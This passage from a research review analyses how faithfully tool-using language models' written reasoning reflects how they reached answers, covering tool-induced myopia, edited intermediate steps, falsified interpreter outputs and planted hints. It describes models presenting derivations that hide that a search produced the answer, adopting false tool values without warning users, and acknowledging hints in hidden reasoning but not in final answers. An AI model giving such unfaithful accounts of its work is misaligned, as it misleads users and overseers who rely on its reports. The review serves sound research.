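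Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size and from the same family as the models in the conflict audit, ignored the result on only 5.1% of the tasks, so size isn't the whole explanation. But looking up a value is different from checking a derivation. A model that has just spent a page deriving 18 has much more reason to doubt an output of 17 than a model that vaguely remembers a stock price. The benchmark's results by domain hint at this. A simple rule-based check put the median rate of ignored results at 12.2% in finance, where remembered values are most likely to seem plausible, and 0.7% in cybersecurity, though Soni warns that the domains differ in other ways too. The main results combine that check with two model judges, whose labels for ignored results agreed only moderately, and there are no human labels.

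The benchmark also counts following the tool as correct even though the value is invented. Outside a test, a model might be justified in questioning an implausible stock price.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies models that follow tool outputs they should reject. The experimenters corrupted a code executor's output, then examined 355 responses that adopted the false value. A judge model found that 312 of them (87.9%) explicitly mentioned some conflict with a tool's result, and that 259 contained the correct value. None of the 355 final answers included a warning to the user.

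These responses all adopted the false value, so we can't use them to estimate how often models follow corrupted outputs, just as we can't use wrong answers alone to estimate how often models override correct outputs. The judge also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, and people checked its conflict labels on search transcripts, not code. Still, when an answer matches the interpreter's output, the model may have had the right value and discarded it, and a user who sees only the final answer couldn't tell.

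## Whether written solutions get worse when models can run code

A model that runs code can accept a correct output too readily and leave out the argument the solution needs. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this tool-induced myopia. With a code interpreter available, the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It may list cases instead of proving a general claim, treat a numerical check as proof, or stop once the code returns something plausible. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the solution also contains the necessary derivation.

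Their opening example asks for the minimum of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

where a, b, c and d are non-negative numbers that add up to 4. The model with the interpreter noted that the expression equals 1 when only one variable is non-zero, and 0.8 when all four are equal. A numerical check then gave 2/3, random sampling found nothing smaller, and the model answered 2/3. The answer is right, but sampling can miss a small region where the expression is lower.

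The proof is short. Since b³ + 4 = b³/2 + b³/2 + 4, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives b³ + 4 ≥ 3b², so a/(b³ + 4) ≥ a/4 − ab/12. Adding the matching bounds for all four terms gives at least 1 − (ab + bc + cd + da)/12. The sum in brackets equals (a + c)(b + d), which is at most 4 because the two factors add up to 4. The minimum is therefore 2/3, reached at a = b = 2, c = d = 0.

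Without the interpreter, the same model looked for a critical point where all the variables are positive and then checked the boundary. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues present this as the sound solution, but the printed solution considers only the symmetric critical point, a = b = c = d = 1, so it doesn't rule out a lower value at an asymmetric one.

### An incomplete proof or an unfaithful account

The sampling solution proves nothing, but it may well be faithful. The model reports that a numerical check produced 2/3, and the transcript gives no reason to doubt it. The same problem can illustrate every combination of proof and faithfulness:

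| | The text shows where 2/3 came from | The text gives 2/3 a different origin |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | The model derives the bound and reads the answer from it | The model finds 2/3 by sampling, then presents the derivation as how it found the answer |
| Incomplete proof | The model reports that sampling found nothing below 2/3 | The model finds 2/3 by sampling, then credits a faulty derivation |

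Mathematicians often guess a result from experiments and publish only the proof. Leaving out the experiments doesn't harm readers who want to know whether the result is true, but it misleads those who want to know how a model arrives at its answers.

The transcripts that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues present as cases of myopia differ in this respect. In one, the task was to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the products add up to the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through three pairings without code and found {6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}. It then ran a script over all 15 ways of forming the pairs, which also found {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. This is one of the clearer transcripts in the literature on what determined the answer, because two of the three sets came from the interpreter and the transcript includes the model's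 acknowledgment of this.

The gap in its argument is also small. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), while the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can be equal only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, which means n is at most 6. With that one line added, a script that tries n = 1 to 6 completes the proof.

In another problem, the model has to find the largest number of squares a "lame king" can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one. The king moves one square horizontally or diagonally but never vertically. The printed solution derives a bound too weak to be useful, then claims that a sharper "cut-counting" argument gives 43 squares, without supplying the argument. It adds that a computer search or a drawn path can confirm the construction. The limit is 43 because every move switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered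 columns. The even columns have 21 squares, so the king can visit at most 22 in the odd ones.

If the model got 43 from a search, its appeal to cut-counting misrepresents where the number came from. The lame-king solution and the solution about consecutive integers are both incomplete, and both count as tool-induced myopia, but only the lame-king solution may also be unfaithful.

Some questions don't need a derivation. In *MathConstraint* (2026), a correct answer can be an arrangement that satisfies a list of constraints, which anyone can check directly. Access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5%, so by the excess fraction, at least 74% of its correct answers with the tool depended on having it. Cutting the number of rounds from eight to four lowered some models' accuracy by up to 37 percentage points. Computation replaced reasoning here too, but it didn't make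 the solutions worse.

### PYMATH and its four measures

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a benchmark, PYMATH, to test for myopia. It consists of 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient by itself. Of these, 1,448 come from Omni-MATH, and the rest come from OlympiadBench, OlympicArena and the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems for evaluation and used the others for training and development.

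This selection excludes problems that code alone can solve completely, such as many finite counting problems. PYMATH therefore concentrates on problems where brute-force search is most likely to be inadequate as a solution.

The team tested seven commercial models with and without their built-in interpreters. With the interpreter, each model decided for itself whether to use it. They applied four measures:

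- Final-answer accuracy is the share of the 1,000 problems answered correctly.
- Win rate comes from pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 reads a model's solutions with and without the tool, scores each from 0 to 5 for errors of logic, assumption, creativity and algebra, and prefers the one with the lower average.
- Miss rate is |missing steps| / |gold steps|, where the gold steps are those in a reference solution and GPT-5 decides which are absent.
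- Process-reward score comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to recognise mistakes.

They calculated the last three only for solutions with correct answers, to measure a model's reasoning separately from its success. In the rubric, "creativity" means choosing an invalid strategy, not merely lacking originality.

A good solution can have a high miss rate if it takes a different route from the reference. If the reference for the four-variable problem were the short proof above, a complete solution by calculus would contain almost none of that proof's steps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it affects solutions with and without code.

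### What changed with the interpreter

In the first version of the paper, average accuracy rose from 37.6% without the tool to 43.3% with it. The miss rate rose from 45.9% to 48.8%, and the process-reward score fell from 76.7 to 71.1. Solutions without the tool won 52.4% of the comparisons. A revised version corrects two of the averages without the tool, to 37.8% for accuracy and 46.2% for the miss rate. The figures for individual models are the same in both:

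| Model | Problems with a call | Accuracy, without → with | Miss rate, without → with | Process-reward score, without → with | Comparisons won without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.4% | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0 → 88.9 | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6 → 85.9 | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6 → 67.9 | 49.0% |
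| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5 → 50.2 | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.3% | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0 → 68.5 | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5 → 78.8 | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8% | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9 → 57.8 | 41.3% |

The average differences are small. After correction, solutions written with the interpreter missed about half a step more of a 20-step reference solution than those written without it. Even without the interpreter, correct solutions missed nearly half of the reference steps.

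The judge slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with the tool and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's. These two models also gained the most accuracy, 19.3 and 12.5 percentage points, while the other five gained an average of 1.3 points. If access to code generally made reasoning worse, we would expect the clearest decline in Claude Opus 4, which used the interpreter on almost every problem. Its process-reward score did fall by 20.1 points, about half of the total decline across all seven models, but the judge compared whole solutions and preferred those written with the tool.

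GPT-4.1-mini has the reverse pattern. Its solutions without the tool won 58.6% of comparisons, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" (58.6 divided by 41.4). Yet it called the interpreter on only 16.4% of the problems. If the share was similar among the problems compared, and the tool-condition solutions that made no calls won half the time, the solutions without the tool would win only 58.2% overall even if they won every comparison that involved a call. Some of the gap must therefore come from chance or from other differences between the two conditions. Chance could explain a sizeable part, because the model answered only 287 problems correctly with the tool, and the standard error for that many comparisons is about three percentage points.

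An interpreter can also be a distraction. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell slightly when it had one. *Beyond Accuracy* gives an example of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has little training in tool use, taking an inefficient and incorrect approach to an AIME problem because Python was available.

Part of the rise in the miss rate may come from comparing different problems. The study's public code, Megagon Labs' *TIM*, calculates the miss rate over the correct solutions in one file of responses at a time. If a model solves more problems with the tool, its miss rate would therefore be averaged over a larger and probably harder set. For example, o4-mini solved 451 problems without the tool and 644 with it. If the 644 include all of the 451, and the model missed 45.5% of steps on those both times, a miss rate of 52.5% on the 193 new problems would account for the whole increase, even though no solution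 had become worse.

This can't explain every model's result. GPT-5 solved only 44 more problems with the tool, and by the same calculation it would have had to miss more than 100% of the steps in those problems. GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate rose by 4.2 points even though it solved fewer problems with the tool. Scoring only the problems that a model solved both with and without the tool would remove most of the uncertainty.

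### More calls and different mistakes

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of interpreter calls: 0–3, 4–7, 8–11, and 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls lost more often to the version without the tool, missed more steps and had lower process-reward scores. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which contained few solutions.

They interpret this as evidence that relying more on tools weakens reasoning, but harder problems could explain both the extra calls and the poorer solutions. They found only weak correlations, at most 0.26, between the miss rate and the length or complexity of the programs. This makes complicated code an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't measure how hard the problems were.

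Difficulty should affect the win rate less, since the judge compares two solutions to the same problem. But the comparison includes only correct answers, which could still bias it. On a very hard problem, a model without code may need good reasoning to get the answer at all, while a model with code can sometimes find it by search. The correct solutions written without code would then look better as problems got harder, even if the tool didn't affect how well the model could reason. Omni-MATH rates its problems for difficulty, so the team could repeat the comparison among problems with similar ratings. Randomly limiting the number of calls would provide stronger evidence.

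The analysis of error types is better controlled, because it includes only problems that a model answered correctly both with and without the interpreter. GPT-5 marked which kinds of error each solution contained:

| Type of error | Models in which it became more common with the tool | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 7 of 7 | +3.1 |
| Assumption | 6 of 7 | +3.4 |
| Creativity | 4 of 7 | −1.3 |
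| Algebra or arithmetic | 3 of 7 | −2.4 |
| No error found | 2 of 7 | −2.1 |

The study's most consistent finding is an increase in unjustified inferences and assumptions. This fits the account of myopia, since a model that treats a numerical check as a guarantee is making an unjustified inference. Calculation errors fell less consistently, and much of the average drop comes from Claude Opus 4, where they fell by 10.3 points. Creativity errors fell in three of the seven models, including by 9 points in Claude Opus 4, although Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write that these errors increase in nearly all cases.

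### The hand-checked sample

To check whether their measures detected myopia, the researchers read some of the solutions themselves. They considered only solutions that had a correct answer, lost to the version without the tool, and contained an error according to the process-reward model. From these, they took the ten with the highest miss rates for each model. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%).

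Every solution checked came from the group most likely to have the problem, so this figure doesn't estimate how common it is overall. Of the 70 most suspicious solutions, 32 did not show myopia, so the automatic measures are a rough guide at best. The researchers don't describe a matching check of solutions written without the tool, some of which may also skip derivations or generalise from a few cases. The abstract of the first version gave the figure as about 55% of high-risk cases, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues left it out of the abstract in the 2026 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

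In this reading, when weaker models used the code's output in place of a derivation, they often signalled it with phrases such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show". GPT-5 more often did so without any signal, so a reader may have to compare the solution with the code to discover that a computation replaced an argument. This bears directly on faithfulness, because GPT-5's solutions can be less informative despite being more polished.

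GPT-5 and the other "thinking" models in the study may also have used hidden reasoning to work out some of the missing steps. That doesn't explain why miss rates also rose for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which answer without a separate reasoning phase.

### How far to trust the graders

GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labelled the errors, and it was also one of the models tested. Language models may favour their own writing, but that bias would have limited effect here because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. The revised paper also describes presenting the solutions in random order, in case the judge tended to favour whichever came first.

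A greater worry is that models may not be able to grade this kind of mathematics reliably. The rubric comes from *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), in which human experts graded proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. An attempt to automate the grading in that study failed, even though the judge model had a grading scheme and a correct solution. Later graders did better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a high correlation between its automatic grader and human experts over 840 solutions by 14 models, but the grader sometimes overlooked high-level logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. Overlooking errors would make the tool look better than it is, while harshness towards unusual solutions would make it look worse, because a valid proof that combines a bound with a computer search could easily seem unusual.

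Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, still describe expert checking as the main method for proofs of this kind. Their grader improved on the best previous one by 26.4% on a standard measure of agreement with human scores, which suggests that such graders had considerable room for improvement when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did their study.

The process-reward scores are even weaker evidence. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the same reward model correctly passed 86.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 29.8% of the faulty ones, and Omni-MATH supplies 86% of PYMATH. The reward model also gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0 and GPT-5 57.5 when neither had the interpreter. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this implausible ranking to the reward model's difficulty with long, self-correcting solutions. They mainly use it to compare a model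 with itself, and report that these comparisons are stable under moderate changes to the solutions. But access to code may change a solution's length and style enough to affect its score.

### Asking and training for derivations

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one follows each problem with an instruction to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

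The other is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For a problem x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the standard loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the original model did. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

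The preferred responses came from GPT-4.1 with the added instruction. To make the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite a passage that followed a block of code so that it relied on the code's output and skipped some of the mathematics. The code, its output and the final answer stayed the same.

| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Wins against the untreated tool version | Process-reward score |
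|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| Interpreter | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| Interpreter and instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| Interpreter and DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

The instruction removed most of the accuracy that the interpreter had added and barely changed the miss rate. DPO did better on both, although it solved only six more problems in 1,000 than the untreated tool version. The first version of the paper describes the instruction as raising the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%. The revised table shows that the second figure comes from comparisons with the untreated tool version, so the baseline should be 50% and the improvement is 2.7 percentage points rather than 7.1.

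Both remedies also lowered the process-reward score below that of the untreated tool version. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues write that DPO doesn't fully restore step-level correctness, but by this measure it made the steps slightly worse. The drop may not mean much, because the reward model is so unreliable on these problems.

Neither remedy tests whether the new derivations produced the answers. Both responses in each DPO pair contain the same code and output, so the training signal comes entirely from the surrounding prose. The model learns to follow an output with a fuller argument, which gives the reader a better solution if the argument is sound. But the prompt for the rejected versions specifies phrases such as "the computation suggests", so training also discourages wording that shows where a number came from. A model that found 2/3 by sampling and then wrote a derivation without mentioning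 the search would probably score better on these measures than one that reported it.

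## Experiments that edit intermediate steps or plant cues

Changing one step of a solution can help show whether the derivation produced the answer, which reading the solution can't settle. An experimenter alters an intermediate result and leaves the question unchanged. If the answer changes to match, it depended on that result. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it without using that step, such as by working directly from the question.

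In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that fill in a structured form before they answer. Developers use such forms because they expect the answer to depend on the entries, so that correcting an entry changes the conclusion, as when a teacher adjusts one line of a marking rubric.

The team chose four tasks in which a fixed rule C turns the completed form into the answer, so that every edit has exactly one correct consequence:

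| Dataset | Task | What the model writes first | Edit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | True or False for each rubric item | Flip items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports a claim | Yes-or-no answers to sub-questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Check a statement against a table | A formal query over the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
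| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Change one value | 788 |

If the model fills in the form correctly, Somov and colleagues change it to imply a different answer (a counterfactual edit). If the model gets the form wrong, they replace it with the right one (a correction). They then insert the edited form into the response as if the model had written it, and the model adds only the answer.

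### One edited rubric

In a worked example from Somov and colleagues, a student explains why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number marked True. Qwen3-8B marks seven items True and gives a grade of 7. The researchers then change one item, on how potential energy relates to ionization energy, from True to False. With six items now marked True, the model gives a 6. The student's unchanged answer still deserves a 7, so the new grade must have come from the edited rubric.

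In Somov and colleagues' example of a correction, a second student's answer deserves a 2, but the model gives it a 6. With the corrected rubric, the model gives a 2. They write that the model's original rubric supported the 6, but only four of its items are marked True. The first grade therefore didn't follow from the model's own rubric, although the second followed from the corrected one.

Two scores keep such cases apart. For item i, let m̂ᵢ be the form the model wrote and ŷᵢ its answer, and let mᵢ* be the edited form and ŷᵢ* the answer after the edit. Then

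F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(mᵢ*) = ŷᵢ*]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. F_ID measures whether the model's answer agrees with its own form, and F_Strong requires it to agree both before and after the edit. The first student's case counts towards both scores and the second student's towards neither. The gap between the scores is the share of items on which the answer matched the form at first but stopped matching after the edit.

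The team tested twelve open models, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Averaging their published scores gives these figures (with the gaps calculated before rounding):

| Dataset | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 23% | 24 |

Somov and colleagues give the three larger gaps as about 18 to 23 points, which matches the averages when the largest model is excluded. The gap can't exceed F_ID, and on TabFact the answers rarely agreed with the models' own queries to begin with, so the small gap there isn't a sign of faithfulness. One small Llama model has a gap of zero on TabFact because both of its scores are zero.

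The models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues take this to mean that editing the form disrupts a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one. But they could test corrections only on items where the model had filled in the form wrongly, and these were probably harder. Corrections are also a weaker test when the answer is yes or no, because a faulty checklist can still imply the right verdict, in which case a model that ignores the correction passes.

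### Hard to compute, or bypassed

A model may fail to follow an edited form because it can't apply the rule. In these tests it has to write the grade immediately, without writing out a count first. Qwen3-8B's grade of 6 for a rubric with four Trues could be a counting mistake. On AVeriTeC, the printed instructions don't state how the checklist determines the verdict, so the model has to infer the rule from a few examples.

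Alternatively, the model may be able to apply the rule but answer from the question. CRUXEval provides the best evidence of this. In one example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the function returns 8. Somov and colleagues change the trace to y = 7, which implies a return value of 14. A model that ignores the trace and recomputes the function from the input will answer 8.

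If difficulty were the main problem, better models should follow the edited trace more often. Among the Qwen3 models, F_ID on CRUXEval rose from 26% at 1.7 billion parameters to 74% at 235 billion, but the gap also rose, from 13 to 58 points. Only about one in five of the largest model's answers that agreed with its own trace still agreed after the edit. A model that reads code well doesn't need the trace to find the answer. RiceChem shows the opposite pattern, with gaps of only 6 to 13 points for the three largest models. The grade there depends on a rubric that the question doesn't contain in finished form, and larger models are better at counting.

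I wouldn't call every such bypass a failure. The edited trace is wrong, since y can't be 7 when the input is 3, and a model that answers 8 gives the function's true output. This is a justified override in the terms used for the transcript audits, though it still shows that the trace didn't determine the answer.

### When a tool applies the rule

Somov and colleagues turned the rule into a tool to remove the difficulty of applying it. The model fills in the form as before, then passes its contents to a function that returns the grade or verdict. They tested eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and TabFact. Most of the gaps fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, which had gaps of 26 and 18 points and apparently had trouble writing the call.

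Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the computation. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it also changes the model's task. Writing a verdict can lead the model to judge the claim, whereas writing a tool call only requires it to copy a list. A model that would have bypassed the checklist when judging could still copy it accurately. Somov and colleagues also report no gap for CRUXEval with the tool, although bypassing seems most likely there.

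The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain too. In the tool study, the gaps without the tool reach 63 points for Qwen3-8B and 62 for Qwen3-1.7B, but the main results for the same models and condition give 41 and 17. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its discussion of prompts has a similar mismatch, with an F_Strong of 46% for Falcon-3 7B in the text and 76% in the full table. The most likely explanation is that the team reran AVeriTeC and left some older figures in place. With either set of figures, the gaps are much smaller with the tool, at most 3 points.

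A more important limit is that Somov and colleagues counted the tool's result as the model's decision. As in the program-aided design, the model wrote nothing after the result and so could not override it. The study therefore tests only whether the model put the right contents into the call. The team also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so none of these figures come from a model with a long chain of thought.

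Making the answer follow the form also lowered accuracy. Across all twelve models, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, but barely changed on RiceChem. The forms were often wrong, and when the models wrote their own answers, they were sometimes right even though the form was wrong. On AVeriTeC, accuracy was highest, at 82%, with no checklist.

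### Asking or training models to follow the edit

A model might ignore an edited form because it contradicts the question and looks like a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore warned the models that someone may have altered the form and told them to prefer it over the question. In a stronger version of the prompt, they called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Averaged over eight models, F_Strong rose by only 2 points on RiceChem and 5 on AVeriTeC, and didn't improve on TabFact.

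The eight-model average leaves out the four largest models, some of which responded more to the strongest wording. On AVeriTeC, that wording raised F_Strong from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. These models could evidently follow the checklist but hadn't treated it as the final authority. Qwen3-235B rose from 70% to 86% on RiceChem, fell from 10% to 1% on AVeriTeC, and stayed at about 15% on CRUXEval.

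Preference training worked better than prompting for some tasks. The team used DPO, the method from the myopia study, with pairs in which the preferred answer follows the edited form and the rejected one sticks to the original. Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its F_ID from 72% to 93%, but its F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. After training, its verdicts nearly always agreed with its own checklists but followed fewer than a third of the edited ones. Training can therefore make answers agree with the text much more often without making them depend on it more.

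Other researchers edit the text of reasoning models directly. In *RFEval* (2026), a language model writes a plausible passage that makes a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong calculation or an ignored constraint, then continues as if it were correct and stops before giving an answer. The experimenters insert this passage into a large reasoning model's trace to see how the model continues. For tool-integrated reasoning, the corresponding experiment is to falsify the interpreter's output and leave the model's text unchanged.

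### Falsifying the interpreter's output

*Tools Fail* (2024), an early experiment of this kind, gave models 300 short arithmetic problems, each with a false calculator result, to test whether they would notice the error. For (2 + 3) × 5, the result might be 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. However, the prompt already contained the result, so the models hadn't written a program or chosen to run one.

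*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* comes closer to the test that tool-integrated reasoning needs. Its code-executor experiment has 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The model writes and runs its own program, and software then changes every number in the output before the model sees it. If the true number is o, the false one is

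o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, with r = 1 + p/100

where s is +1 or −1 and p is the size of the error in per cent. For an output of 250 and an error of 20%, the model would see 300, 208.333, −300 or −208.333. In the small-error condition, p lies between 1 and 100, so the false number is at most twice or at least half the true one, apart from its sign. In the large-error condition, it can be about 100 times too big or too small.

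The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model gives the false value as its final answer. The experimenters also calculate this rate on only the problems the model solves without a tool in at least two of three attempts. They call this second figure the override rate, meaning that the tool's result overrides the model's own answer. This report has so far used "override" in the opposite sense.

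| Model | Accuracy without a tool | Adoption, small errors | Adoption, large errors | Adoption of small errors on problems it can solve unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 87.6% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
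| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

When a model adopts a false value, its answer must have come from the execution result, because neither the question nor correct reasoning would have led to that number. Execution therefore determined the answer in about a third of these runs. This happened even where the model didn't need the tool (last column).

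These experiments count adopting the false value as a failure, and for a user it is one. The same figures also bear on what determines the answer. A program-aided system would adopt the false value every time, whereas the tool-integrated models departed from the output in most runs, often with good reason. A low adoption rate like Muse Glimmer's doesn't mean the model ignored the output, since it may have read it and seen that it couldn't be right.

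The thinking versions of both Qwen3 models adopted fewer small errors than the ordinary versions, as we would expect if they used the extra text to check results. But the smaller thinking model adopted slightly more large errors than its ordinary version. Models were also more likely to adopt a false value for powers and logarithms than for addition and remainders. This fits the distinction between necessary and redundant execution, since a model has less basis for rejecting a result it can't easily check. Reversing the sign made a false value less convincing. When the sign was right, the models adopted about half of the false values even on problems they could solve unaided.

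How the false output was presented mattered even more. In a comparison of six models, the models adopted it 40.2% of the time on average when it came from their own call, but 1.8% when it came in a user message and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading for context. With false search results, the rate was at least 75% in all three conditions. The conditions also differ in whether the model has a tool and how the exchange is laid out, so models may trust the output because they have just run a program rather than because of the word "tool". Either way, tests that place a false calculation in the prompt, as *Tools Fail* did, may greatly underestimate how much models rely on code they have run themselves.

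The problems in this experiment are simple sums already written as expressions, so the models don't have to formalise them. On GSM-Hard, the large-number word problems that Gao and colleagues made from GSM8K, the average adoption rate was 21.5%. The 14 models include no specialised mathematics models with public training recipes, such as ToRL, and none of the tasks is as hard as an AIME problem. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) applies a similar test to models that work with images, replacing each tool output with a corrupted one.

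### What the reasoning contains when the model gives in

The 355 adopting responses described in the section on transcript audits came from the smaller thinking Qwen3 model. Results for the larger one were similar: a judge found some mention of a conflict in 96.0% of its adopting runs and the correct value in 64.2%. In those 64.2%, the answer followed the interpreter even though the text contained the right number. In Xu and colleagues' transcripts, models often kept to their own reasoning when the tool was right, so models don't generally favor either the tool or their own reasoning.

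For GPT-5.4-mini, the judge found a conflict in only 4.1% of adopting runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such doubts. Users would rarely learn about them either way, since only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false value across the search and code experiments included a warning, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer.

The experimenters also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of three open models, taken just after the first output. It separated true outputs from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random false output higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The classifier may have picked up on signs of the falsification, which can turn a whole number into a long decimal or a positive result into a negative one, so its accuracy doesn't necessarily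 show that the models represented the output as false. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with false outputs generally lowered adoption, but at the highest setting all three models also lost accuracy when the output was correct.

In the six-model comparison, prompting the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered average adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with true outputs stayed at nearly 100%. Asking them to disclose conflicts had almost no effect on adoption (38.6%).

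### Planted hints

Experimenters falsify a tool's output to test what determines the answer. In cue tests, they plant information that can sway the answer, such as a suggestion from the user, and check whether the chain of thought mentions its influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 198 from the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA Diamond. He used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, information about how the question was graded, and material that would be unethical to use. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and he checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in each.

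The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Across all the models, the rate was higher for hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%) than for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answer text. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Suppression is a strong word, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword can appear in the thinking text without the model stating that the hint changed its answer. Still, a reader who sees only the final answer will miss most of what the thinking text contains.

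These rates also depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

All of these hints were part of the question. Code output reaches a model through a different channel, which could affect how readily the model acknowledges it.

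### The same cue in a tool's result

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, varied the channel directly. Their evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 samples with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 controls without one. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. Other cues concern the user's ethics, expertise or attitude to authority.

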